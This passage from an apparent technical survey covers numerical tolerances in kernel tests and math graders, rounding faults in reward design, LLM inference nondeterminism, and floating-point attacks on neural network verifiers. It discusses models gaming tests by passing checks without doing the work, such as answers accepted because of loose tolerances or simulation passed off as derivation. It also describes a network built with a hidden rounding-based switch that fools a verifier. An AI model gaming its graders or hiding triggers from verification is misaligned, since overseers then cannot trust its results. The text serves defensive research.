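A designer can instead set the tolerance by measuring the errors of correct programs. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, records the largest error in each test run of a correct program, takes the 95th percentile over all runs, and multiplies it by 1.5. This gives a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. For attention in FP16, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023.

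With the new tolerances, the test rejected 82.4 percent of runs from seven faulty programs, up from 73.2 percent. The gains were largest for softmax programs that mishandled the end of a row. For one of these in FP16, the share rose from 28 to 66 percent. The new tolerances also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the old ones had rejected none.

Sarkar lists four assumptions: there is a correct program to measure, the 64-bit reference is right, the test inputs are typical of real ones, and the factor of 1.5 is suitable. The assumption about test inputs is the hardest to guarantee. Sarkar set the tolerances and counted false alarms on the same correct runs, so the 1.1 percent false-alarm rate may be too optimistic for new inputs. When Shi applied the same rule to other libraries and then tested later runs, the rule rejected between 31 and 41 percent of correct runs, and at least 90 percent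 when the inputs were close to zero.

Shi also tested fixed tolerances under the most favorable conditions, choosing them after seeing every correct run and every planted fault. With separate tolerances for each operation and format, these found 52 of 53 faults in Liger and rejected no correct run. On inputs close to zero, the same tolerances rejected 70 percent of correct runs. A calibrated tolerance can therefore work very well on the inputs used to calibrate it and still be unusable on others. A designer who uses one in a reward has to keep the training inputs within the range covered by the calibration.

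### Checking intermediate results

A test that checks only the final output can miss a fault because later steps can shrink its effect. Yoo and colleagues therefore compared the result of every step with a reference. They ran a correct program 20 times and set the tolerance for each step at the largest error they saw plus three standard deviations.

The table shows how often each test rejected the second language-model block, in 20 BF16 runs per version.

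| Version of the program | Final output, tolerance 0.01 | Final output, tolerance 0.1 | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalisation without subtracting the mean | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Approximate formula for one function | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sums in BF16 instead of FP32 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of a weight matrix missing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Last addition missing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong function | 20 | 20 | 20 |

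Checking every step caught two faults that testing only the final output, at a usable tolerance, missed completely or most of the time. But neither method caught sums computed in BF16, a precision downgrade like those in the NVIDIA study. In FP32, where final-output tests already worked well, checking every step made almost no difference.

The method needs typical calibration inputs, as Sarkar's does. It also assumes the program can be divided into the same steps as the reference. GPU programs often gain speed by merging steps so that the intermediate results never reach main memory, and then those results can't be compared with the reference's. Yoo and colleagues can use the method because their system builds each program from separately tested parts. They kept KernelBench's FP32 tolerance of 0.0001 in their main experiments so that others could compare the results.

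### An error bound for every number

Shi's own tool, numoracle, calculates how large the error may be for each number in each output. An engineer writes a reference program and a precision plan that lists where rounding happens and to which format. The tool runs the reference in 64 bits on the same input as the program under test and tracks how far rounding could have moved each result.

A worst-case calculation would give very wide limits. If a program adds n numbers and each rounding has a relative error of at most u, the total error can reach about

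n · u · Σ|terms|

The tool assumes that rounding errors are zero on average, whatever the earlier errors were. They then partly cancel, and the limit becomes

λ · √n · u · Σ|terms|

where λ sets how rarely a correct program may exceed it. By default, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a million per call, which for an output of a million numbers gives a λ of about 7.7. For a sum of 10,000 terms, the limit is then about 13 times tighter than the worst case.

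Errors with a common source do not cancel, so the tool also has to record where each error came from. Suppose a program stores the number 1.005859375 in BF16, which rounds it to 1.0078125, then multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the results. The same error of about 0.00195 enters the sum 4,096 times and adds up to exactly 8. If the tool treated these errors as independent, its limit on the total error would be 1.42, and it would reject a correct program every time. Because it records their shared source, it sets the limit at 17.1.

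Shi planted 124 faults in programs from three libraries, such as an extra rounding step or a sum computed in too short a format. A fault counted as found if the test rejected the faulty program and accepted the correct one on the same input. The tool found 116 of the faults, while tests with four kinds of fixed tolerance found between 59 and 83. The tool raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct programs on each of two GPU models. The table gives the results for Liger.

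| Test | Correct runs rejected | Faults found (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 50 |
| PyTorch defaults | 24% | 40 |
| Formula based on the format and the length of the sum | 3.3% | 30 |
| Both tolerances 0.01 | 0.2% | 26 |
| Best of 400 tuned settings with few false alarms | At most 1% | 31 |

The guarantee against false alarms depends on four assumptions. Rounding errors must average zero, which they don't for inputs such as a long list of identical values. The GPU's arithmetic and its functions, such as the exponential, must be as accurate as a calibration run suggests. The numbers must stay within the range of their formats, and the tool's own 64-bit calculation must be accurate enough. The engineer's precision plan must also be correct. During development, Shi's plan for one program gave the wrong format for a multiplication, and the tool rejected correct runs until Shi corrected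 it.

A stricter mode drops the first assumption and uses worst-case limits, which are two to four times as wide for some long calculations, so the tool misses more faults. When the third assumption fails, the tool returns no verdict. This happened in 634 runs per GPU when Shi used unusual inputs, and a designer who uses the test as a reward would have to decide how to score such a run. Checking a Liger program took a median of 83 times as long as running it, though the check still took only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU.

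The choice of test inputs can matter as much as the tolerance, because some faults are detectable only on certain inputs. Normalisation programs add a tiny constant before taking a square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Adding it in the wrong place changes ordinary outputs by about one part in a million, far less than BF16 rounding does, so the tool missed all three planted faults of this kind. On inputs about as small as the constant, the outputs changed by orders of magnitude, and the tool found all three.

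Shi's planted faults came from fixed rules, not from a model trained to pass the test. The results show that the tool is much better at finding ordinary mistakes, but a program selected during training because it passes the test may be harder to catch.

### Testing the program inside a model

Another way to test a GPU program is to run it inside the software that would use it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealisticTritonBench*, with 31 tasks taken from real changes to AI software. After ordinary tests of each program's output, they installed it in the full software and measured the accuracy and speed of the language model running there. They argued that this makes cheating harder, because a program that skips its work should also damage the model's answers. On average, the language models that wrote the programs completed 18.7 percent of the tasks, and their programs preserved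 the full model's accuracy in 47.7 percent of cases.

This avoids deciding which numerical errors matter, but it works only if the accuracy test exercises the new program. A fault that affects only very long inputs will not show up in a test with short questions. The accuracy score also needs its own tolerance, because a correct program that rounds differently can change a few answers.

### Graders of mathematical answers

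A program that grades mathematical answers needs a tolerance if it accepts rounded numbers. To accept 0.333 for 1/3, it has to allow an error of 0.1 percent. It will then also accept 1,000 in a counting problem whose answer is 1,001. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, the program accepts 0 for a probability of 0.004, for the same reason that KernelBench accepted zeros. It also accepts π (about 3.1416) when the correct answer is √2 + √3 (about 3.1463).

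A model that can run code could also get an accepted number without solving the problem. If the question asks for an exact probability near 0.5, a simulation with a million random trials will typically come within 0.0005 of it. An engineer who needs the number might accept that, but a designer who wants the model to learn to derive the formula would be rewarding simulation instead. These cases follow from the arithmetic, which doesn't show how often models benefit from them in training. To find out, a researcher could regrade a sample of accepted answers with an exact test and read the working behind those that fail.

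Many problems need no tolerance. In the AIME competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the grader can require an exact match. For an answer such as √2 + √3, the grader can require a formula and check algebraically that it equals the reference answer. If a problem needs a decimal answer, the problem's author can specify the number of decimal places, and the grader can accept an error of up to half a unit in the last place.

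## How do researchers tell a rounding fault from a badly chosen reward or from chance?

An agent may behave badly because its reward favours the wrong behaviour, because rounding altered the numbers it learned from, or because one training run was unlucky. Researchers can rarely tell which from the behaviour alone, but they can change the arithmetic, the reward or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) one at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

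### Tests of the reward and the arithmetic

| Test | What a positive result proves | What a negative result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the returns of the wanted and the observed behaviour in FP64 | If the observed behaviour earns more, the reward is badly chosen | If the wanted behaviour earns more, the reward ranks these two correctly |
| Recompute the stored rewards in FP64 | If they differ, the agent learned from the wrong numbers, perhaps without harm | If they match, any numerical fault lies in a later step |
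| Retrain with one format changed | If behaviour changes across many seeds, precision matters at that step | If it does not, rounding there is harmless or both formats share the fault |
| Multiply all rewards by a constant, or add one | If behaviour changes, a clip, a range limit, rounding or a training setting depends on the size of the reward | If it does not, the sizes tested revealed no such dependence |
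| Count overflows, values at the end of a range, and ties | Many of them show where information disappears | A count of zero clears only the places where the program counted |

The second test needs the raw observations. If the program logged only the BF16 reward, converting it to FP64 will not restore the lost digits. An engineer can also run the value network in FP64 with the same weights and count how often the preferred action changes. Matching actions rule out a rounding fault only in the final calculation, because training in a low-precision format may already have pushed the weights in the wrong direction.

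Retraining in a longer format cannot reveal an error that the format didn't cause. Simulated swimmers that gained energy from a coarse time step would gain the same energy in FP64, and an integer score wraps around regardless of the network's format.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by it, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ranking if every episode lasts T steps, because each policy's return then rises by the same amount:

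c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If an agent can end its episode early, adding a constant changes the task.

Scaling a reward and shifting it reveal different faults. Scaling changes which rewards a program clips, overflows or underflows. It hardly affects absorption, because floating-point precision is relative, and multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent. Adding a constant before the program stores the reward can preserve digits that would otherwise be lost. Neither change isolates rounding, since larger rewards also cause larger updates. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ranked thousands of reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed a simple task. When they changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. With group normalisation, scaling cancels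 out almost completely, so an unchanged result doesn't help identify the fault.

### A heating controller with three faults

Suppose a team trains an agent to heat an office. Every ten minutes, the agent sets the heating to off, low or full. The reward for each step is 1 if the temperature is comfortable, minus 0.0005 for each kilowatt-hour used. Low heating uses 1 kilowatt-hour per step and full heating uses 3. To save memory, the team stores the rewards in BF16 and keeps everything else in FP32. The trained agent often uses full heating when low would do, and it heats the empty building at weekends. In one of six runs, it lets the office go cold on working days.

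The team first scores these behaviours in FP64. A comfortable time step earns 0.9995 with low heating and 0.9985 with full heating, so the reward correctly favours low heating. At weekends, low heating still earns 0.9995, while leaving the building cold earns 0. The weekend heating comes from a badly chosen reward, because the specification counts comfort even when the building is empty.

In the log, the reward for every comfortable step is stored as exactly 1. BF16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.9995 and 0.9985 both round to 1. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 does not help, since 999.5 and 998.5 both round to 1,000. Subtracting 1 before storing the rewards does help, because −0.0005 and −0.0015 remain clearly distinct in BF16. Every episode lasts one day, so subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best. After retraining with the shifted rewards, energy use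 falls from about 290 to 150 kilowatt-hours a day. Storing the original rewards in FP32 has the same effect, which confirms that rounding caused the waste. With either change, the controller still heats the building at weekends.

To investigate the remaining failure, the cold office, the team trains 20 more agents with FP32 rewards. Three of them also let the office go cold, so the failure does not require BF16. At that rate, six runs would include at least one failure 62 percent of the time, so one cold office in six runs is consistent with chance. The team may still want a more reliable training method.

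### Why identical runs differ

The third test relies on a program giving the same result when nothing has changed. Results often differ anyway, because the hardware and batch size can change the order in which the program adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding affects language models' results. They ran four models under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers in all 12 set-ups. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups on the 2024 AIME problems, in percentage points.

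| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, so one changed token early on can lead to a different chain. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. A model that tossed a fair coin for each problem would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, about the same as the first model in BF16. On a set of 500 maths problems, the first model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only about 1 point between set-ups, although more than 90 percent of its answers differed somewhere. In FP32 only 2.2 percent differed, so rounding changed most of the BF16 answers but had little effect on the average over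 a large test.

Rounding differences start to change a model's output where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave them 46.64 and 46.65 percent, putting "have" slightly ahead. An average over all prompts can understate how often this happens in near-ties. Wu and Xu found that the top token from one BF16 program differed from FP32's on 1.8 percent of all prompts, but on 23 percent of the 39 prompts where the two leading raw scores were less than 0.25 apart. They recommend setting separate limits on such differences for each kind of prompt, including near-ties.

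Numerical differences matter less when tokens are drawn at random and results are averaged over many answers. With 64 answers per AIME problem, average accuracy varied between set-ups by less than 1 point in every format, and for the first model it varied more in FP32 than in BF16. Random draws alone can cause a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points here, so these figures do not show that one format is better.

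*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes such differences to changes in batch size, not to processor threads finishing in a random order, as engineers often assume. Most operations in a language model return identical numbers when a program repeats them on the same batch. Wu and Xu's measurements are consistent with this, since each of their nine set-ups exactly reproduced its own results on 25 prompts. On a public server, however, the batch size changes with the traffic, which changes how the program splits a long sum into blocks (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

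The lab's remedy is to split each sum in the same way at every batch size, which requires new versions of normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers before the change and a single answer after it. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a later explanation of the work, reports that before the change all the runs agreed for 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 another. LMSYS has built the method into SGLang, a widely used sampling program. The method is slower because the program can no longer pick whichever split keeps the processor busiest at each batch size.

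Another remedy is to run the model at higher precision, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before use. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between set-ups. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that LayerCast is still slow, because the processor has to read the larger FP32 copy of each weight, and that some differences can remain, though fewer, because the order of addition can still vary. The paper's program, ReproFuse, converts the weights inside the multiplication step, which halves this memory traffic.

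A reproducible program can still be inaccurate. A BF16 program that always adds in the same order will round away the same small bonus every time. Reproducibility helps with diagnosis because an engineer can replay a failed run exactly and look for the first step where a higher-precision version gives a different result.

### How many seeds are enough?

Even with reproducible arithmetic, comparing one BF16 run with one FP32 run proves little, because a tiny numerical difference can change the data the agent collects. *Re-running an RL Experiment and Getting a Different Answer*, one researcher's account, describes two runs with the same code, seeds and GPU model. Their learning curves overlapped for the first few thousand steps, then slowly separated and ended at clearly different levels. The value estimates differed first. The researcher blames small differences between the two GPUs but reports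 no test that confirms this. If a change that small can alter a run's outcome, so can a change of format, even when neither format is better on average.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much runs vary. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and d the difference between formats that the engineer wants to detect. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. This requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors, so each format needs

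n ≈ 16(σ/d)²

runs. A difference as large as σ takes about 16 seeds per format, and one half as large takes about 63. For very large differences the formula gives only a few seeds, and the true number is slightly higher because the engineer also has to estimate σ from those few runs.

On the HalfCheetah task, Wu's repaired FP16 agent scored 253 points more than the FP32 agent on average, but single runs varied by about 560 points. Wu ran each format five times, and reliably detecting a true difference of 253 points would take about 80 runs per format.

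Researchers can distinguish the effect of a number format from chance with fewer runs when collapses are frequent. Suppose all three BF16 runs collapse and all three FP32 runs succeed. If the format made no difference, all three collapses would occur in the BF16 runs 1 time in 20. With four runs in each format, the same split would occur 1 time in 70. Researchers need far more runs when collapses are rare. If one run in five collapses, five runs will all succeed 33 percent of the time, and an engineer needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collapse.

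### Proofs that fail in the deployed network

Training more agents and testing them on more inputs can never cover every case. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has some property for every input in a region. For a driving policy, the property might be that the car brakes whenever an obstacle is near. Most research uses image classifiers, where the property is that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to some small amount.

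A complete verifier should always find either a proof or a counterexample. MIPVerify, for example, searches a region for the smallest lead that the correct label's score has over its nearest rival. If this lead is positive, the label cannot change within the region. Like an action gap, the lead can be small enough for rounding to reverse the choice. The verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, although both it and the network round at every step.

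Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to find inputs that break MIPVerify's claims. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the altered version in which the correct label had the smallest lead. They changed that version's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping changes that reduced the lead, to try to make the real network give the wrong label. They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, with five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the fastest method, which also rounds the most.

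The dimmed images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the success rate does not apply to ordinary images. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found similar violations for unaltered test images. Such failures are hard to notice in ordinary comparisons of verifiers because the standard test problems have no known answers, as *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out.

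Someone who designs the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one unit sometimes adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. FP64 numbers of that size are 16 apart, so unless the 1 is added last, it is lost to absorption and the sum is 0 instead of 1. The deployed network added the 1 last, but the verifier added it earlier and therefore treated the unit as permanently off.

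They used this unit as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network outputs the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify reported that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on 4.38 percent of the test images, the same figure as for the network without the switch. The correct figure was 100 percent, because brightening that one pixel is enough to cause an error.

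Zombori and colleagues' defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel, and their sum is a positive or negative number much larger than 1 in magnitude. About half the time, this leaves the switch permanently off. Otherwise the switch still works but no longer depends on rounding, and in one such network the verifier detected it for 98.3 percent of the test images. The network's ordinary accuracy did not change. Zombori and colleagues propose the defence only against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

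Even a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can miss behaviour that rounding causes when the network runs. A unit that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order gives 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in FP32. A designer could make the network behave harmfully when the unit gives 0, and a proof about the exact network would miss it. The behaviour might also appear only on some machines, because the order of addition can depend on the hardware and the batch size.

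Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, for example changes of 0.1 when the claim covers only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a tiny error by any factor. A verifier can instead use directed rounding, as interval iteration does, to compute bounds that include every rounding error in the deployed program. Such a proof holds only for the formats and operations it covers, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers to state these explicitly. Zombori and colleagues add that if the order of addition can vary, the proof has to cover every possible order. Batch-independent computation would reduce the number of orders to check.

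Another remedy is to restrict the network to coarsely spaced numbers. Suppose every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005. Rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then removes the error, so the verifier and the deployed network agree. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks than ordinary ones.

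### A precise reward for the wrong task

A verifier proves only the property someone has written down. A proof that the heating controller never lets the office exceed 25 degrees would be correct even though the controller heats an empty building. The precision tests have the same limit because they compare the computed reward with the specified reward, so a bad specification passes if the program follows it exactly.

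Booth and colleagues found that experts often design rewards that favor the wrong behavior. They asked 30 experienced practitioners to design a reward for an agent in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. For 53 percent of the experts, the best policy under their reward differed significantly from the intended one. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking. More digits would not help, because that policy is the best one for the reward exactly as written.

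Booth and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way many experts chose rewards. They rated how good each situation was on its own, but the agent adds up rewards over time. If the agent can stay in a situation with a modest reward, its total there can exceed the reward for reaching the goal.

In a grid this small, a program can compute the best policy for the reward as written, and the designer can compare that policy with the intended behaviour before training. If the policy is wrong, the fault is in the reward. If it is right but the trained agent behaves differently, the fault is in the training. Most tasks are too large for this, so a designer can only compare the returns of a few chosen behaviours, and will miss any unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to include.
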